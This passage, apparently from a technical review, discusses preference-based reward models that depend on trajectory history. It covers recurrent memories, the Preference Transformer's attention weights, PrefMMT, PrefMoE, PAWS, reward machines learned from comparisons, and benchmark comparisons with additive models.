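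No people took part in these experiments, and the labels were far more informative than human comparisons. If two trajectories have returns of 40 and 10, return labels show the gap of 30 as well as which trajectory is better, which is all a comparison shows. Early and colleagues note this difference, and also that people label less data and make mistakes. They tested only the effect of mistakes, by swapping returns between trajectories. On nearly every measure, they had to swap at least 30% of the labels before the network with the skip connection did as badly as the network without a memory did on correct labels. This result is encouraging about noise, but it doesn't show whether a few hundred comparisons would be enough to learn a memory.

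### Passing the memory to the agent

When an agent trains on the learned reward, the recurrent model sits between the agent and its environment. At each step, the model updates its memory, adds the two numbers to the state the agent receives, and outputs the reward. The memory resets to h₀ at the start of each episode. The two numbers give the agent the extra information that makes the reward Markovian, as in the planning research of the 1990s, but here the model has learned that information from data.

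The agents needed this information, since those trained on the true reward but shown only their position did poorly. Agents that used the model with the skip connection came closest to the performance of agents given both the true reward and the true hidden state, and outperformed them in Timer and Lunar Lander. In Lunar Lander, they were the only agents trained on a learned reward that reliably learned to hover. Early and colleagues suggest that the learned memory was easier for a policy to use than the true hidden state, and that some errors in the learned reward may have helped.

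### Rewards from the past, weights from the whole clip

Early and colleagues considered transformers but thought them an unnatural fit, because a transformer carries no memory forward in time. Kim and colleagues used one for their Preference Transformer, which they trained on human comparisons of segments lasting 100 steps, or three seconds of video.

The network first converts the state and the action at each step into separate 256-dimensional vectors and adds the same position embedding to both. A causal transformer layer then computes a summary x<sub>t</sub> for each step t, using only steps 1 to t.

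The final attention layer turns each summary into a query, a key and a value. The value is a single number, rather than a list of numbers as in an ordinary transformer, and serves as the step reward r̂<sub>t</sub>. Because x<sub>t</sub> contains nothing from later steps, neither does the reward. The attention in this layer is not causal, however, so the layer compares each step's query with the keys of all the steps in the segment. For example, a fall at step 80 can change the weight of step 20 without changing its reward.

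Write α<sub>it</sub> for the attention that step i gives to step t. For each i, these numbers are positive and sum to 1, because they come from a softmax. The layer's output for step i is an average of the step rewards with these numbers as weights:

$$z_i = \sum_{t=1}^{H} \alpha_{it}\, \hat r_t$$

The network averages the H outputs to get the segment's score. Changing the order of the two sums turns this average into a weighted sum of step rewards:

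$$G(\sigma) = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{i=1}^{H} z_i = \sum_{t=1}^{H} \Big(\frac{1}{H}\sum_{i=1}^{H} \alpha_{it}\Big)\, \hat r_t = \sum_{t=1}^{H} w_t\, \hat r_t$$

The importance weight w<sub>t</sub> is therefore the average attention that step t receives from all the steps in the segment. This model changes only the score that goes into the Bradley-Terry formula, although the survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) presents it as an alternative to Bradley-Terry.

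Suppose a segment has three steps in which a robot walks well, stumbles and recovers, with step rewards of 3, −3 and 1. The first step's query matches the stumble best, the second step's query matches all three equally, and the third step's query matches the recovery best:

| | Walks | Stumbles | Recovers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step reward | 3 | −3 | 1 | |
| Attention from step 1 | 0.11 | 0.79 | 0.11 | z₁ = −1.93 |
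| Attention from step 2 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | z₂ = 0.33 |
| Attention from step 3 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.79 | z₃ = 0.79 |
| Importance weight | 0.18 | 0.41 | 0.41 | G = −0.27 |

The three outputs average −0.27, which is also the sum of the step rewards multiplied by their importance weights. The unweighted average of the step rewards is 0.33, so the attention to the stumble changes the clip's score from mildly good to mildly bad.

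### An average instead of a sum

The attention weights from each step sum to 1, so the importance weights also sum to 1. The score is therefore a weighted average of the step rewards and always lies between the lowest and the highest. Kim and colleagues describe the additive model as the special case in which every importance weight is 1, but their network cannot produce those weights, because equal weights over H steps are each 1/H.

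Averaging step rewards instead of summing them makes no difference for segments of equal length H, because the network can compensate by making each step reward H times as large. It does matter when segments differ in length. An average doesn't reflect how long a clip lasts, so duration neglect is built into the model's design rather than learned from the labels.

A weighted average can approximate several of the rules that researchers have written as formulas. If every query attends to the step with the highest reward, the score is the maximum reward. If half the queries attend to the most extreme step and the other half to the last step, the score is the peak-end score. The network can learn any of these rules without anyone choosing one in advance.

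The weights also affect what the network learns from each label. In the additive model, a label moves all the step rewards in a segment by the same amount. With weights, it moves each reward in proportion to the step's weight, so in the example the reward for the stumble moves more than twice as far as the reward for walking. If a step's weight is near zero, the label hardly affects its reward.

### Training the policy without the weights

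After fitting the network to the labels, Kim and colleagues use it to assign a reward r̂<sub>t</sub> to every recorded step, discarding the importance weights. The policy then learns to maximise the discounted sum of these rewards, which differs from the score fitted to people's choices.

In the example, the clip of the stumbling robot has a fitted score of −0.27, while a clip of a robot that stands still and earns 0 at every step has a score of 0. The model therefore gives the stumbling clip only a 43% chance of being preferred, correctly predicting a preference for the other clip. But the unweighted step rewards add up to 1 for the stumbling clip and 0 for the other, so an agent trained on them would learn to stumble rather than stand still.

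Discarding the weights also gives full influence to steps whose rewards the labels barely determined. The damage may be limited in practice, because similar steps may get more weight in other segments, and the network can apply what it learns from those. However, the training does not guarantee this.

Keeping the weights is difficult in practice because a step in the middle of a long recording belongs to 100 different 100-step segments and may have a different weight in each. A program could average these weights for recorded data, but an agent that is still acting has no later steps from which to compute them. Kim and colleagues list two uses of the weights as future work, in reinforcement learning and in choosing more informative pairs for people to label.

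The step rewards come from a sliding window. To get the reward at step 250, the program feeds steps 151 to 250 into the network and uses the last of the 100 rewards it outputs. Once an episode is long enough to fill the window, all of the policy's rewards come from this last position and depend on 100 steps. Most of the rewards the network produced while learning from labels depended on fewer steps, since the first reward in a segment depends on one step and the fiftieth on fifty.

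The labels do not determine how the network divides a segment's score among positions. If nearly all the attention goes to the last step, that step's reward can contain the score of the whole segment. At each step of training, the policy would then earn the score of the preceding three seconds. If the attention is spread evenly and each reward describes only its own step, the policy earns quite different rewards, even though both models fit the labels equally well. The window also limits how much history the reward can depend on. A key that the agent picked up 101 steps ago is no longer in the window, whereas a recurrent memory could in principle retain it for the whole episode.

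Agents trained on these rewards can still learn behaviour that depends on history. With 300 human labels, a simulated one-legged robot learned to do double backflips, which require the reward to track the number of rotations. An agent whose reward depended only on the current state and action failed to learn the trick. The mismatch between the fitted score and the policy's objective therefore does not always prevent learning, though we cannot judge from one successful trick how much it harms performance on other tasks.

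### Giving the policy some history

In their main experiments, Kim and colleagues trained policies that took only the current state as input, even though the reward depended on up to 100 steps. The same state and action could therefore earn different rewards, depending on steps that were not in the policy's input. Agents with the same limitation did poorly in the tasks used by Early and colleagues.

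In an appendix to *Preference Transformer*, Kim and colleagues gave the policies some history by appending the reward predicted for the previous step to the current state, then retrained them. They did this with their own model and with the LSTM of Early and colleagues, which they had adapted to learn from comparisons. The scores below are averages over four tasks, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and an expert scores 100.

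| | Current state only | With previous reward |
|---|---|---|
| Maze tasks, Preference Transformer | 49.4 | 37.8 |
| Walking and hopping tasks, Preference Transformer | 83.7 | 76.9 |
| Maze tasks, LSTM | 24.3 | 20.0 |
| Walking and hopping tasks, LSTM | 71.0 | 51.9 |

With the Preference Transformer, scores fell on seven of the eight tasks. On the eighth, a hopping task, the average rose from 69 to 80, but individual runs varied by about 30 points. Kim and colleagues think the scores fell because the learning algorithm assumes Markovian rewards and its developers had tuned its settings for them.

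That explanation is plausible, but the test is weak evidence about whether history helps a policy, because the policy received only one number from the past, the previous reward. In the key task, that reward is 0 both before and after the agent picks up the key, so the policy could not use it to determine whether the agent had the key. A test closer to the design of Early and colleagues would give the policy the summary x<sub>t</sub>, which can hold whatever the reward depends on.

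### States and actions in separate streams

In *PrefMMT*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2024) also used a transformer that reads the past, but reorganised its inputs. They argue that people judge actions in relation to the situation. For example, a direct movement may be fine when a robot carries something sturdy, while a fragile object calls for a smooth arc.

PrefMMT first processes the states and the actions separately, each with its own three-layer causal transformer. It then combines information from the two streams through *cross-attention* in both directions, with queries from one stream and keys and values from the other. The cross-attention is also causal, so no step uses information from later steps. Finally, the network averages the two streams to get one reward per step.

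Zhao and colleagues contrast this with earlier models that treat a trajectory as a single kind of data, but the difference is smaller than that suggests. The Preference Transformer also receives states and actions as separate inputs and can attend from one to the other. PrefMMT changes how the model combines them, and this seems to matter. When Zhao and colleagues removed the cross-attention stage, the average policy score fell from 88 to 71 on walking and hopping tasks and from 56 to 38 in mazes. Removing the separate processing of states and actions instead lowered the averages to 78 and 38. But both reduced versions also had fewer layers, so some of the loss may reflect a smaller network.

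PrefMMT also removes the layer for importance weights and scores a segment by summing its step rewards. Zhao and colleagues still describe each reward as weighted because attention shapes it, but that attention determines which earlier inputs influence a reward, not how much the reward counts in the total. Since PrefMMT fits the labels with an unweighted sum, there are no weights to discard before training the policy. Removing the weights does not limit the judgments it can represent, because history-dependent rewards can add up to any score. PrefMMT keeps the sliding window, though, so it remains uncertain how the network divides a score among the steps.

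### Several experts for labellers who disagree

Some later models keep this general design but try to handle unreliable labels. In *PEARL*, Liu, Du and colleagues (2024) replace the single number for each step's reward with a mean and a variance, to represent uncertainty about the reward. In *PrefMoE*, Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026) start from the observation that labellers may apply different standards, which a single reward has to average.

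PrefMoE extends PrefMMT. It has four copies of the cross-attention stage, called experts, and each produces its own reward for every step. A small additional network reads the whole segment and gives the experts mixing weights g<sub>k</sub> that sum to 1. The step reward is then

$$\hat r_t = \sum_{k=1}^{4} g_k(\sigma)\, \hat r_t^{\,k}$$

In PrefMoE, if one expert assigns a step a reward of 2, another assigns it −1, and their weights are 0.8 and 0.2, with zero for the other experts, the step's reward is 1.4. These weights apply to experts, whereas the Preference Transformer's weights apply to steps in the trajectory. PrefMoE also uses its weights during policy training, recomputing them for every position of the sliding window.

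With a single expert, PrefMoE is identical to PrefMMT, so comparing the two shows the effect of adding experts. Using labels from 100 crowd workers, PrefMoE's average score on walking and hopping tasks rose from 77.4 with one expert to 84.3 with four. Yuan and colleagues attribute the gain to differences between labellers. In support of this, when the number of labelled pairs was held fixed, the advantage was negligible with ten labellers and grew as more people contributed.

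The design cannot fully represent such differences, however, because its mixing weights depend on the clip, not on who is judging it. If one person always favours speed and another always favours balance, PrefMoE still predicts the same probability for both people on any given pair of clips.

### Using whole segments to train the policy

Taranovic, Celik and colleagues (2026), in *PAWS*, address the gap between fitting whole segments and rewarding single steps. Their network learns an *advantage* for each step, a measure of how good an action is compared with the alternatives in the same state, and a segment's score A(σ) is the sum of these advantages. Instead of giving the policy separate rewards, PAWS trains it to imitate the recorded actions, and each action counts in proportion to

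$$e^{A(\sigma)/\lambda}$$

All the actions in a segment therefore get the same weight, based on the whole segment's score. The setting λ controls how strongly the policy favours the best segments. The program never uses the division of the score among steps, so its unreliability no longer matters.

On ten simulated manipulation tasks with 500 labels each, policies trained this way succeeded 78% of the time. Using the advantages of single steps instead reduced success to 67% with a simple network and 63% with a transformer. Taranovic and colleagues also used one fitted transformer and varied only the length of the segments in policy training. Success fell from 78% with 64-step segments, the length used for the labels, to 64% with eight-step segments. This is good evidence that the way a policy uses a preference model can greatly affect how well the policy performs.

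The size of the effect depends partly on the data. Each recording came from one of four policies of different skill, so a segment was usually good or bad throughout. Taranovic and colleagues acknowledge that PAWS is less suitable for segments that mix good and bad actions, such as one in which a robot walks well and then trips, because imitating the whole segment would also mean imitating the trip.

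With whole-segment training, the transformer did no better than a simple network that processes one step at a time. The labels in the main experiments came from a script that compared segments by how probable their actions were under a skilled policy that depended only on the current state. The labels therefore contained no dependence on history to learn, so the result does not count against history-dependent models. Taranovic and colleagues suggest next using attention to weight the steps within a segment, which would bring importance weights into policy training, where Kim and colleagues had left them out.

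### Comparing two videos at once

All the models described so far score each segment separately and then compare the scores. *Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a vision-language model with about four billion parameters that takes both videos as input and predicts which one better carries out a written instruction. Such a predictor could represent a viewer whose opinion of a clip depends on the clip beside it, which no model with separate scores can do. However, the design does not guarantee that swapping the two videos reverses the prediction.

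The same network also estimates, for each frame of the first video, how much of the task the robot has completed. Each estimate depends only on the frames up to that point. When Robometer supplies rewards to a robot, it takes a single video as input and uses the progress estimates, without predicting a preference. The comparisons influence the reward only through the parts of the network that both predictions share.

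Liang and colleagues trained Robometer on more than a million trajectories from 21 kinds of robot. They reduced each video in a pair to eight frames so that the model could not use length as a clue to quality. They generated the labels automatically by pairing successful attempts with failed ones, videos that matched the instruction with videos of other tasks, and ordinary videos with rewound ones. A fully reversed video contains the same frames as the original, so a model that adds up a value for each frame would score the two equally, and Robometer has to use the order of the frames to tell them apart. Because no person compared these videos, the training shows how to build an order-sensitive preference predictor at a large scale, but not whether people combine the moments of a clip in the same way.

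## Reward machines learned from preferences

A recurrent network or a transformer stores information about history as lists of numbers, from which it is hard to tell how the model will score an unfamiliar trajectory. A *reward machine* stores the same kind of information in a diagram small enough to read. It is a finite automaton, a device with a fixed number of states that moves from one state to another in response to events, and it outputs a reward at every move.

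### The key task as a machine

In the definition that Xu and colleagues use, a reward machine has a finite set of machine states (one of which is the starting state), a list of events that can be true or false at each step, and two functions. If the machine is in state v and ℓ is the set of events that are true at this step, δ(v, ℓ) is the next machine state and σ(v, ℓ) is the reward. A separate event detector turns the environment's states and actions into events. Papers in this field call the detector's output "labels", which are unrelated to people's choices between clips.

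The key task needs two events, "in the key zone" and "on the treasure", and two machine states, "no key" and "has key". The machine starts in "no key", where every step gives a reward of 0. A step in the key zone moves it to "has key", and it stays there. In "has key", each step on the treasure gives 1 and every other step gives 0. The machine state adds the one bit of memory needed to make this reward Markovian.

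Xu and colleagues build on a learning algorithm that also uses the diagram. The algorithm keeps separate estimates of how good each action is in each machine state, and after every step it updates all of them using the reward the machine would have given in each state. An agent that walks onto the treasure without the key therefore still learns what that step is worth with the key.

An engineer can check from the diagram that no sequence of events produces a reward before the key zone is reached. Standard algorithms can also determine whether two machines give the same rewards for every possible sequence, however long. Nobody can check a recurrent network's learned memory as completely.

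Because a reward machine has a finite number of states, it represents some simple tasks clumsily. In the Timer task, where the treasure changes from a penalty to a reward after step 50, a machine would need 51 states to count the steps. Early and colleagues' network used only two numbers. Their network also learned from positions alone that the key zone mattered, whereas a reward machine can use only events that somebody has already named and built a detector for.

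### Learning a machine from two kinds of question

Xu and colleagues learn machines from rewards that the agent observes. Hsiung, Biswas and Chaudhuri (2023), in *Automata Learning from Preference and Equivalence Queries*, instead learn them from a teacher's answers to questions. In their algorithm, REMAP, the teacher compares two sequences of events and says which is better, or that they are equally good. From time to time the teacher also checks a complete machine and, if it is wrong, supplies a counterexample, a sequence that the machine scores wrongly, together with its correct value.

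REMAP adapts L\*, an algorithm that Dana Angluin published in 1987 for learning automata from the values of individual sequences. Both rely on the idea that two histories can share a machine state only if every continuation is worth the same after one as after the other. "Visited the key zone" and "took a detour" need different states because the treasure is worth more after the first. The algorithm works as follows:

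1. It sets up a table in which each row is a sequence of events so far and each column is a possible continuation. Each cell stands for the value of the row's sequence followed by the column's. The value is not yet known, so the program fills the cell with an unknown such as x.
2. It sorts all the sequences in the table by asking the teacher to compare pairs. If the teacher judges two sequences equally good, they share one unknown. Otherwise the program records an inequality.
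3. It looks for gaps. If adding an event to a row's sequence produces a pattern of unknowns that no row has, that longer sequence becomes a new row. If two rows match but stop matching once the same event follows both, the program adds a column that exposes the difference.
4. It makes each distinct pattern a machine state. A constraint solver, a program that finds numbers satisfying a list of conditions, then gives each unknown a value from a fixed list.
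5. It presents the resulting machine to the teacher. After a counterexample, it adds that sequence and all its opening stretches as rows, records the correct value, and returns to step 2.

Hsiung and colleagues illustrate this with two events, a and b, which could stand for a robot waiting and pressing a button. A sequence is worth 1 if the robot waits any number of times, then presses the button once and stops, and 0 otherwise.

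The program first asks the teacher to compare the empty sequence, a and b. The teacher judges the empty sequence and a equal, so both get the unknown x. It prefers b, which gets the unknown y, with y > x. Since no row has the pattern y yet, b becomes a row, and the teacher compares ba and bb with the rest. Both tie with the empty sequence. The table now has two patterns, and because the only permitted values are 0 and 1, the solver sets x = 0 and y = 1. In the resulting machine, a press (b) leads from the x state to the y state, and any further event leads back.

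The teacher rejects this machine with the counterexample bab, whose correct value is 0. The machine scores it 1, because after a press and a wait it is back where it started. Once b, ba and bab are all rows, the program finds that the empty sequence and ba have the same value but differ after another press. It therefore adds a column for one more b:

| Events so far | Value now | Value after one more b |
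|---|---|---|
| None | x | y |
| b | y | x |
| ba | x | x |
| bab | x | x |

The three distinct patterns are the three states of the correct machine: not yet pressed, just pressed, and spoiled. The teacher accepts this machine. The finished table covers 14 sequences, including the one-event extensions of each row.

### What the guarantee requires

Hsiung and colleagues prove that REMAP always stops with the smallest correct machine. If that machine has n states and there are k possible values, the teacher has to judge at most n + k − 1 proposed machines. In the example the limit is four, and two were enough.

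The proof assumes that a finite machine determines the teacher's preferences, that the teacher always answers consistently, and that the learner and teacher both know the events and the possible values. It also requires a teacher who can find a counterexample whenever one exists and state its correct value. People could rarely do this by inspecting a diagram, so a second version tests each proposed machine on randomly drawn sequences. To be 95% sure that the final machine misjudges no more than 5% of such sequences, the teacher must check 74 sequences for the first proposed machine and 130 for the fifth.

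In simulations of 14 tasks from two grid worlds, the exact version always recovered the correct machine. The sampling version recovered it more reliably when each check used more sequences.

Preferences are used because people find comparing easier than giving numbers, so asking them for the correct value of a counterexample partly defeats the purpose. The question is fairly easy to answer when the only values are "good" and "not good", but harder when there are ten levels.

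Another difficulty is that REMAP scores a sequence by its final state, so its aggregation rule is to take the last value. In the key task, an agent that fetches the key, reaches the treasure and then walks off ends on a step worth 0. REMAP's teacher would rank this sequence no higher than wandering about, though most people watching the clips would rank it much higher.

### Machines whose rewards add up

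*Learning Quantitative Automata Modulo Theories* (Hsiung, Chaudhuri and Biswas, 2024) describes QUINTIC, a method that handles sequences scored by a sum, a discounted sum or a product. The learner must be given the teacher's scoring rule in advance, so the method cannot be used to discover how people combine moments into a score.

Sums also make comparisons less informative. Suppose one clip's total rises from 5 to 7 in its last step while another's rises from 3 to 4. The first clip is ahead before and after the step, and both clips improve. These comparisons would come out the same if the second clip had risen from 3 to 6, even though its last step would then be worth more than the first clip's instead of less. The program therefore has to guess which steps are worth the same, build a machine on that guess, and backtrack if the teacher rejects the machine.

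QUINTIC recovered all 25 of its simulated target machines. It also worked when the teacher said that a value was wrong without giving the right one, although the solver then usually needed more time. This removes one obstacle to using human teachers, but their answers still have to be consistent.

Both algorithms choose their own questions, so they cannot simply run on an existing set of labels. Rahmani and Fu (2025) start from a fixed set of comparisons in *Automata Learning of Preferences over Temporal Logic Formulas from Pairwise Comparisons*. They prove that deciding whether any machine of a given size fits the comparisons is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Their algorithm recovers the smallest correct machine only if the comparisons include certain revealing pairs.

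Their machines can also represent pairs that a person cannot rank. In their example, a robot bee pollinates flowers, and its supervisor most prefers that it pollinate tulips first and then another kind. The supervisor cannot rank pollinating only tulips against pollinating two kinds in the wrong order. The Bradley-Terry formula cannot express this, and Christiano and colleagues discarded such pairs. However, a "can't tell" label might also mean that the clip was unclear, in which case a learner would be wrong to treat it as a gap in the person's preferences.

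*Learning Formal Specifications from Membership and Preference Queries* (Shah, Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues, 2023) combines comparisons with yes-or-no questions about whether a sequence meets the specification. Adding the comparisons often reduced the number of yes-or-no questions needed. The combination may feel natural to people, since they can easily say whether a robot did a task when the task has a clear end.

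### An automaton in place of the labeller

Alinejad, Velasquez and colleagues (2025), in *RLAF*, reverse the direction. They start with a finished automaton and use it to generate preferences. The automaton tracks how many subgoals the agent has completed in the right order, and a trajectory τ gets the score

$$\text{score}(\tau) = w_s N_s(\tau) - w_d\, d(\tau)$$

where N<sub>s</sub> is the number of completed subgoals, d is the distance from the agent's final position to the next subgoal, and w<sub>s</sub> is much larger than w<sub>d</sub>. Take weights of 10 and 1 in the key task. An agent that has the key and stands six squares from the treasure scores 10 − 6 = 4. An agent standing on the treasure without the key, seven squares from the key zone, scores −7.

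The program uses these scores only to rank pairs of trajectories. It then fits a step reward that depends on both the environment's state and the automaton's state, so that the preferred trajectory's discounted sum of rewards is higher by at least a set margin. A second version of the score adds up transition values for the automaton, which are taken from an agent trained in a simpler environment.

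In six simulated environments, including one where a warehouse robot must fetch a scanner, scan a zone and deliver an item, agents trained this way generally learned at least as efficiently as agents with hand-written rewards or an ordinary reward machine. The comparison may favour RLAF because its score includes the distance to the next subgoal, whereas the reward-machine agents received only a reward of 1 for each correct transition and a small penalty for each step.

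Alinejad and colleagues also prove that the learned policy is nearly optimal if the learned returns are numerically close to the true returns. Rankings alone cannot ensure this, as the example of the robots on the ledge showed. RLAF is useful when an engineer can specify the order of a task's stages but not sensible rewards for them. It provides no evidence about human preferences, because its labels come from a scripted automaton with memory.

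### Uncertain and unnamed events

A machine can also fail because its event detector makes mistakes. The "noisy labels" in Parać, Nodari and colleagues' *Learning Robust Reward Machines from Noisy Labels* (2024) are uncertain event readings. Suppose an agent is in the key zone on 5% of steps, and its detector is right 90% of the time whether or not the agent is there. By Bayes' rule, a reading of "key zone" is then correct only about 32% of the time (0.045/(0.045 + 0.095)). An ordinary reward machine would switch to "has key" at the first false alarm and stay there.

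Their method, PROB-IRM, instead keeps a probability for each machine state. It learns the machine by minimising the machine's description length plus a penalty for each attempt the machine fails to explain. In simulated grid worlds, its agents performed about as well as agents with hand-written machines. The method needs a list of events, the detectors' error rates and a reliable signal of whether each attempt succeeded.

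*Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2026) learns both the reward machine and the events it takes as input. An earlier paper by the same group, *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Policies* (2025), took the events as given. Both learn from an expert's behaviour. If the expert acts differently in the same place after two different paths, those paths must lead to different machine states. The 2026 paper uses a solver to search for a grouping of places into events, and a machine over those events, that together satisfy this constraint for every such pair of paths.

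On a grid of 16 cells, the method recovered a patrol through four rooms and which cells belonged to each room, but not the rooms' names. Using every path of up to nine steps produced about 414 million pairs of paths to separate. Choosing the pairs that best divided the remaining candidate machines cut this to about 292,000, even with paths of up to 13 steps. But the learner had to know how the environment works, the maximum size of the machine, and how likely the expert was to take each action after each path. Preference labels contain much less information than those probabilities, and a robot's camera images are far harder to sort into events than 16 cells.

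The methods differ in what they need, and none of their experiments used answers from people:

| | Learns from | Needs in advance | Source of the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| REMAP | Comparisons and corrected machines | Events and possible values | Simulated teacher |
| QUINTIC | Comparisons and corrected machines | Events, possible values and aggregation rule | Simulated teacher |
| RLAF | Ranked trajectories | The whole automaton | The automaton |
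| PROB-IRM | Successes, failures and uncertain events | Events and detector error rates | Simulated environment |
| Shehab and colleagues | An expert's action probabilities | Model of the environment and maximum machine size | Simulated expert |

### Questions for a human teacher

In the experiments with exact REMAP, sorting N sequences took about 0.21 × N ln N comparisons. The theory gives an upper limit on N. For a machine with four states, two possible values, three kinds of event and counterexamples of at most five steps, the limit is 1,044 sequences, which would take about 1,500 comparisons to sort. Christiano and colleagues' contractors would need about one and a quarter to two hours at their usual speed. Events can occur together, so each new kind doubles the number of combinations. With six kinds, the same calculation gives about 14,000 comparisons and 12 to 20 hours. These are worst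 cases, and a designer can rule out combinations that never happen. Still, Kim and colleagues taught a simulated robot to do double backflips with only 300 labels.

Filling the table can also require asking about sequences that no agent has produced, such as three presses in a row after a wait. Somebody would then have to stage the clips or ask people to judge written descriptions.

Inconsistent answers are a more serious obstacle. If a teacher errs 10% of the time, about 150 of 1,500 answers are wrong. Asking every question five times and taking the majority would require 7,500 questions and still leave about 13 wrong answers, assuming the errors are independent. A single false tie can merge two unknowns that should differ. The program may not detect an error, because efficient sorting skips any comparison whose result already follows from earlier ones, and so may never encounter a contradiction.

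*Residual Reward Models* (2025) distinguishes a labeller who is unsure only about close comparisons from one who flips answers at random, producing labels that no reward function can explain. A Bradley-Terry model can average over both kinds of error to some extent. REMAP assumes every answer is correct, and Hsiung and colleagues leave inconsistent answers to future work. One remedy would be to use PROB-IRM's penalty, so that the learner could keep a small machine that contradicts a few odd labels instead of adding states to fit them.

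Even when the teacher is perfectly consistent, the solver can fail if the teacher notices small differences. In the button example, suppose the teacher slightly prefers waiting to pressing twice, because waiting wastes less effort. The table then has three levels of value but only two permitted numbers, so the solver finds no solution. Adding a third number solves this case. A preference for smooth movement is harder to handle, because smoothness varies continuously and depends on how velocity changes from one step to the next. If the state leaves out velocity, a machine that divides speed along each of three axes into ten bands needs up to 1,000 states just to store the last movement.

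The step reward in RLAF suggests a way around this problem. A small machine could track whether the robot has the key, and a neural network could use that information, along with the robot's position and velocity, to score how smoothly the robot moves. Alinejad and colleagues used rankings that depended only on subgoals, distances and transition values, so they did not test whether such a model could learn a graded preference from people.

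## Whether history-dependent models fit human labels better

A history-dependent model fits human labels better than the additive model if it predicts held-out labels more accurately. Most published comparisons instead report how well agents trained on each model's reward perform, measured by the benchmark's own task reward or success rate. These scores don't reliably show which model fits better, because the advantage of a better fit can be lost while the agent trains, and an agent can score higher because its reward was easier to learn from.

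### The original comparison

Kim and colleagues compared three reward models on human labels: the additive model, the LSTM of Early and colleagues, and their own Preference Transformer. In the AntMaze tasks, a four-legged robot walks through a maze to a goal. In the locomotion tasks, the one-legged Hopper or the two-legged Walker has to move forward. In the manipulation tasks, a robot arm lifts a cube or puts a can in a bin. The researchers did the labelling themselves, comparing 100 to 1,000 pairs per dataset. Each reward model then supplied rewards to the same offline algorithm, implicit Q-learning (IQL).

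The table gives average policy scores over four datasets of each kind. For AntMaze and locomotion, a random policy scores 0 and an expert 100. The manipulation scores are success rates in per cent.

| | True task reward | Additive | LSTM | Preference Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AntMaze | 59 | 20 | 24 | 49 |
| Locomotion | 84 | 62 | 71 | 84 |
| Manipulation | 79 | 73 | 69 | 75 |

The transformer's advantage is large in the mazes and slight in manipulation, where the LSTM did worse than the additive model. In locomotion, the transformer's average is 21 points higher than the additive model's, but 18 of those points come from one dataset, hopper-medium-replay, which contains everything a Hopper agent did while it was still learning. The transformer scored 85 on that dataset, and the additive model scored 12 with a standard deviation of 30 between runs. On both Walker datasets, the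 two models scored within two points of each other.

Kim and colleagues also compared the trained AntMaze agents by eye, without knowing which reward model had trained each one, and preferred those trained with the transformer. This comparison has the same limitation as the policy score, because the evaluators would prefer a better agent whatever made it better.

The agent learned double backflips only with a history-dependent reward, which is stronger evidence that history can matter. But a double backflip is defined by its two rotations, so recognizing one requires counting them. We cannot infer from this result how often history matters when people judge ordinary walking.

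### Scripted labels as a control

Kim and colleagues repeated the experiment with a scripted labeller. Its labels are additive by construction, so human psychology cannot explain any advantage the transformer has on them. If people judge non-additively, that advantage should be larger on human labels.

| Transformer's lead over the additive model | Human labels | Scripted labels |
|---|---|---|
| AntMaze | 29 | 24 |
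| Locomotion | 21 | 0.5 |
| Manipulation | 2 | 0.3 |

In AntMaze, most of the transformer's lead also appears with scripted labels, where it scored 50 and the additive model 26. The lead is five points larger with human labels, but that difference is smaller than the variation between runs on several of the datasets. The AntMaze lead is therefore poor evidence about how people judge clips. Kim and colleagues suggest that the transformer uses history to produce a better-shaped reward. The benchmark's own reward is zero until the robot is close to the goal, so a learned reward that rises along the way gives the algorithm much more to learn from.

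The locomotion results look more promising, because the lead appears only with human labels. But the same pattern would appear if the additive model had trained badly on those labels. Its average fell from 80 with scripted labels to 62 with human ones, mostly because its score on hopper-medium-replay fell from 63 to 12.

### Retuning the additive model

Hejna and Sadigh (2023), in *Inverse Preference Learning*, trained their own version of the additive model on the same human labels, again with IQL. It averaged about 88 on locomotion and 80 on manipulation, compared with 84 and 75 for the Preference Transformer. On hopper-medium-replay it scored 70, up from 12 for the earlier version, although the runs still varied widely (standard deviation 35). The Preference Transformer's lead, which had seemed specific to human labels, therefore disappears when the additive model is better trained. They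 did not test AntMaze.

They attribute the improvement to careful tuning and to *data augmentation*, which means altering existing training examples to make extra ones. For most of the datasets, their program took random 64-step sections from the 100-step segments and kept the original label. They consider this unsuitable for history-dependent models, whose rewards depend on the removed steps. They did not measure how much the cutting helped the additive model. In their paper's new method, which fits the labels without a separate reward network, cutting added between one and four points on the four datasets they checked, so tuning may have mattered more.

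Cutting the clips at random is also odd if their endings decide the labels. A random 64-step section of a 100-step clip misses all of the last ten steps about 73% of the time. If people had often chosen a clip because the robot in the other clip fell at the very end, many of the shortened pairs would have kept the label but lost the fall that explained it. The additive model still did well, which suggests that such endings were uncommon in these clips or that the model tolerated the label errors.

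This comparison somewhat favours the additive model, since Hejna and Sadigh copied the transformer's scores from Kim and colleagues and did not retune it. Each of their averages also comes from five runs instead of eight. Even so, the additive model scored higher on only five of the eight datasets. History may still be useful, but Kim and colleagues' locomotion and manipulation scores give little reason to think a model needs it to fit people's labels.

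### Crowdworkers and three learning algorithms

In *Uni-RLHF*, Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024) collected labels on a much larger scale, from about 100 paid crowdworkers with no background in reinforcement learning or robotics. They fitted an additive network and a transformer similar to that of Kim and colleagues, then used the rewards to train policies with three offline algorithms: IQL, conservative Q-learning (CQL) and TD3BC. Besides locomotion and AntMaze, they used tasks in which a robot hand turns a pen, opens a door or hammers a nail. The table of average policy scores lists the additive model's score first in each pair and the transformer's second.

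| | IQL | CQL | TD3BC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locomotion | 73.3 / 69.1 | 50.1 / 55.7 | 51.9 / 71.8 |
| AntMaze | 55.9 / 56.1 | 37.1 / 50.1 | 23.8 / 25.4 |
| Robot hand | 49.3 / 54.1 | 40.2 / 42.2 | 1.8 / 5.6 |

With human labels, the transformer is ahead in eight of the nine comparisons, once by only 0.2 points. With scripted labels, it is ahead in four of nine. This difference would be expected if human labels contain something that an additive model misses, and Yuan and colleagues suggest that the transformer's ability to capture key events brings it closer to human judgment. But the nine comparisons with human labels use only three sets of labels, and each score averages only three runs.

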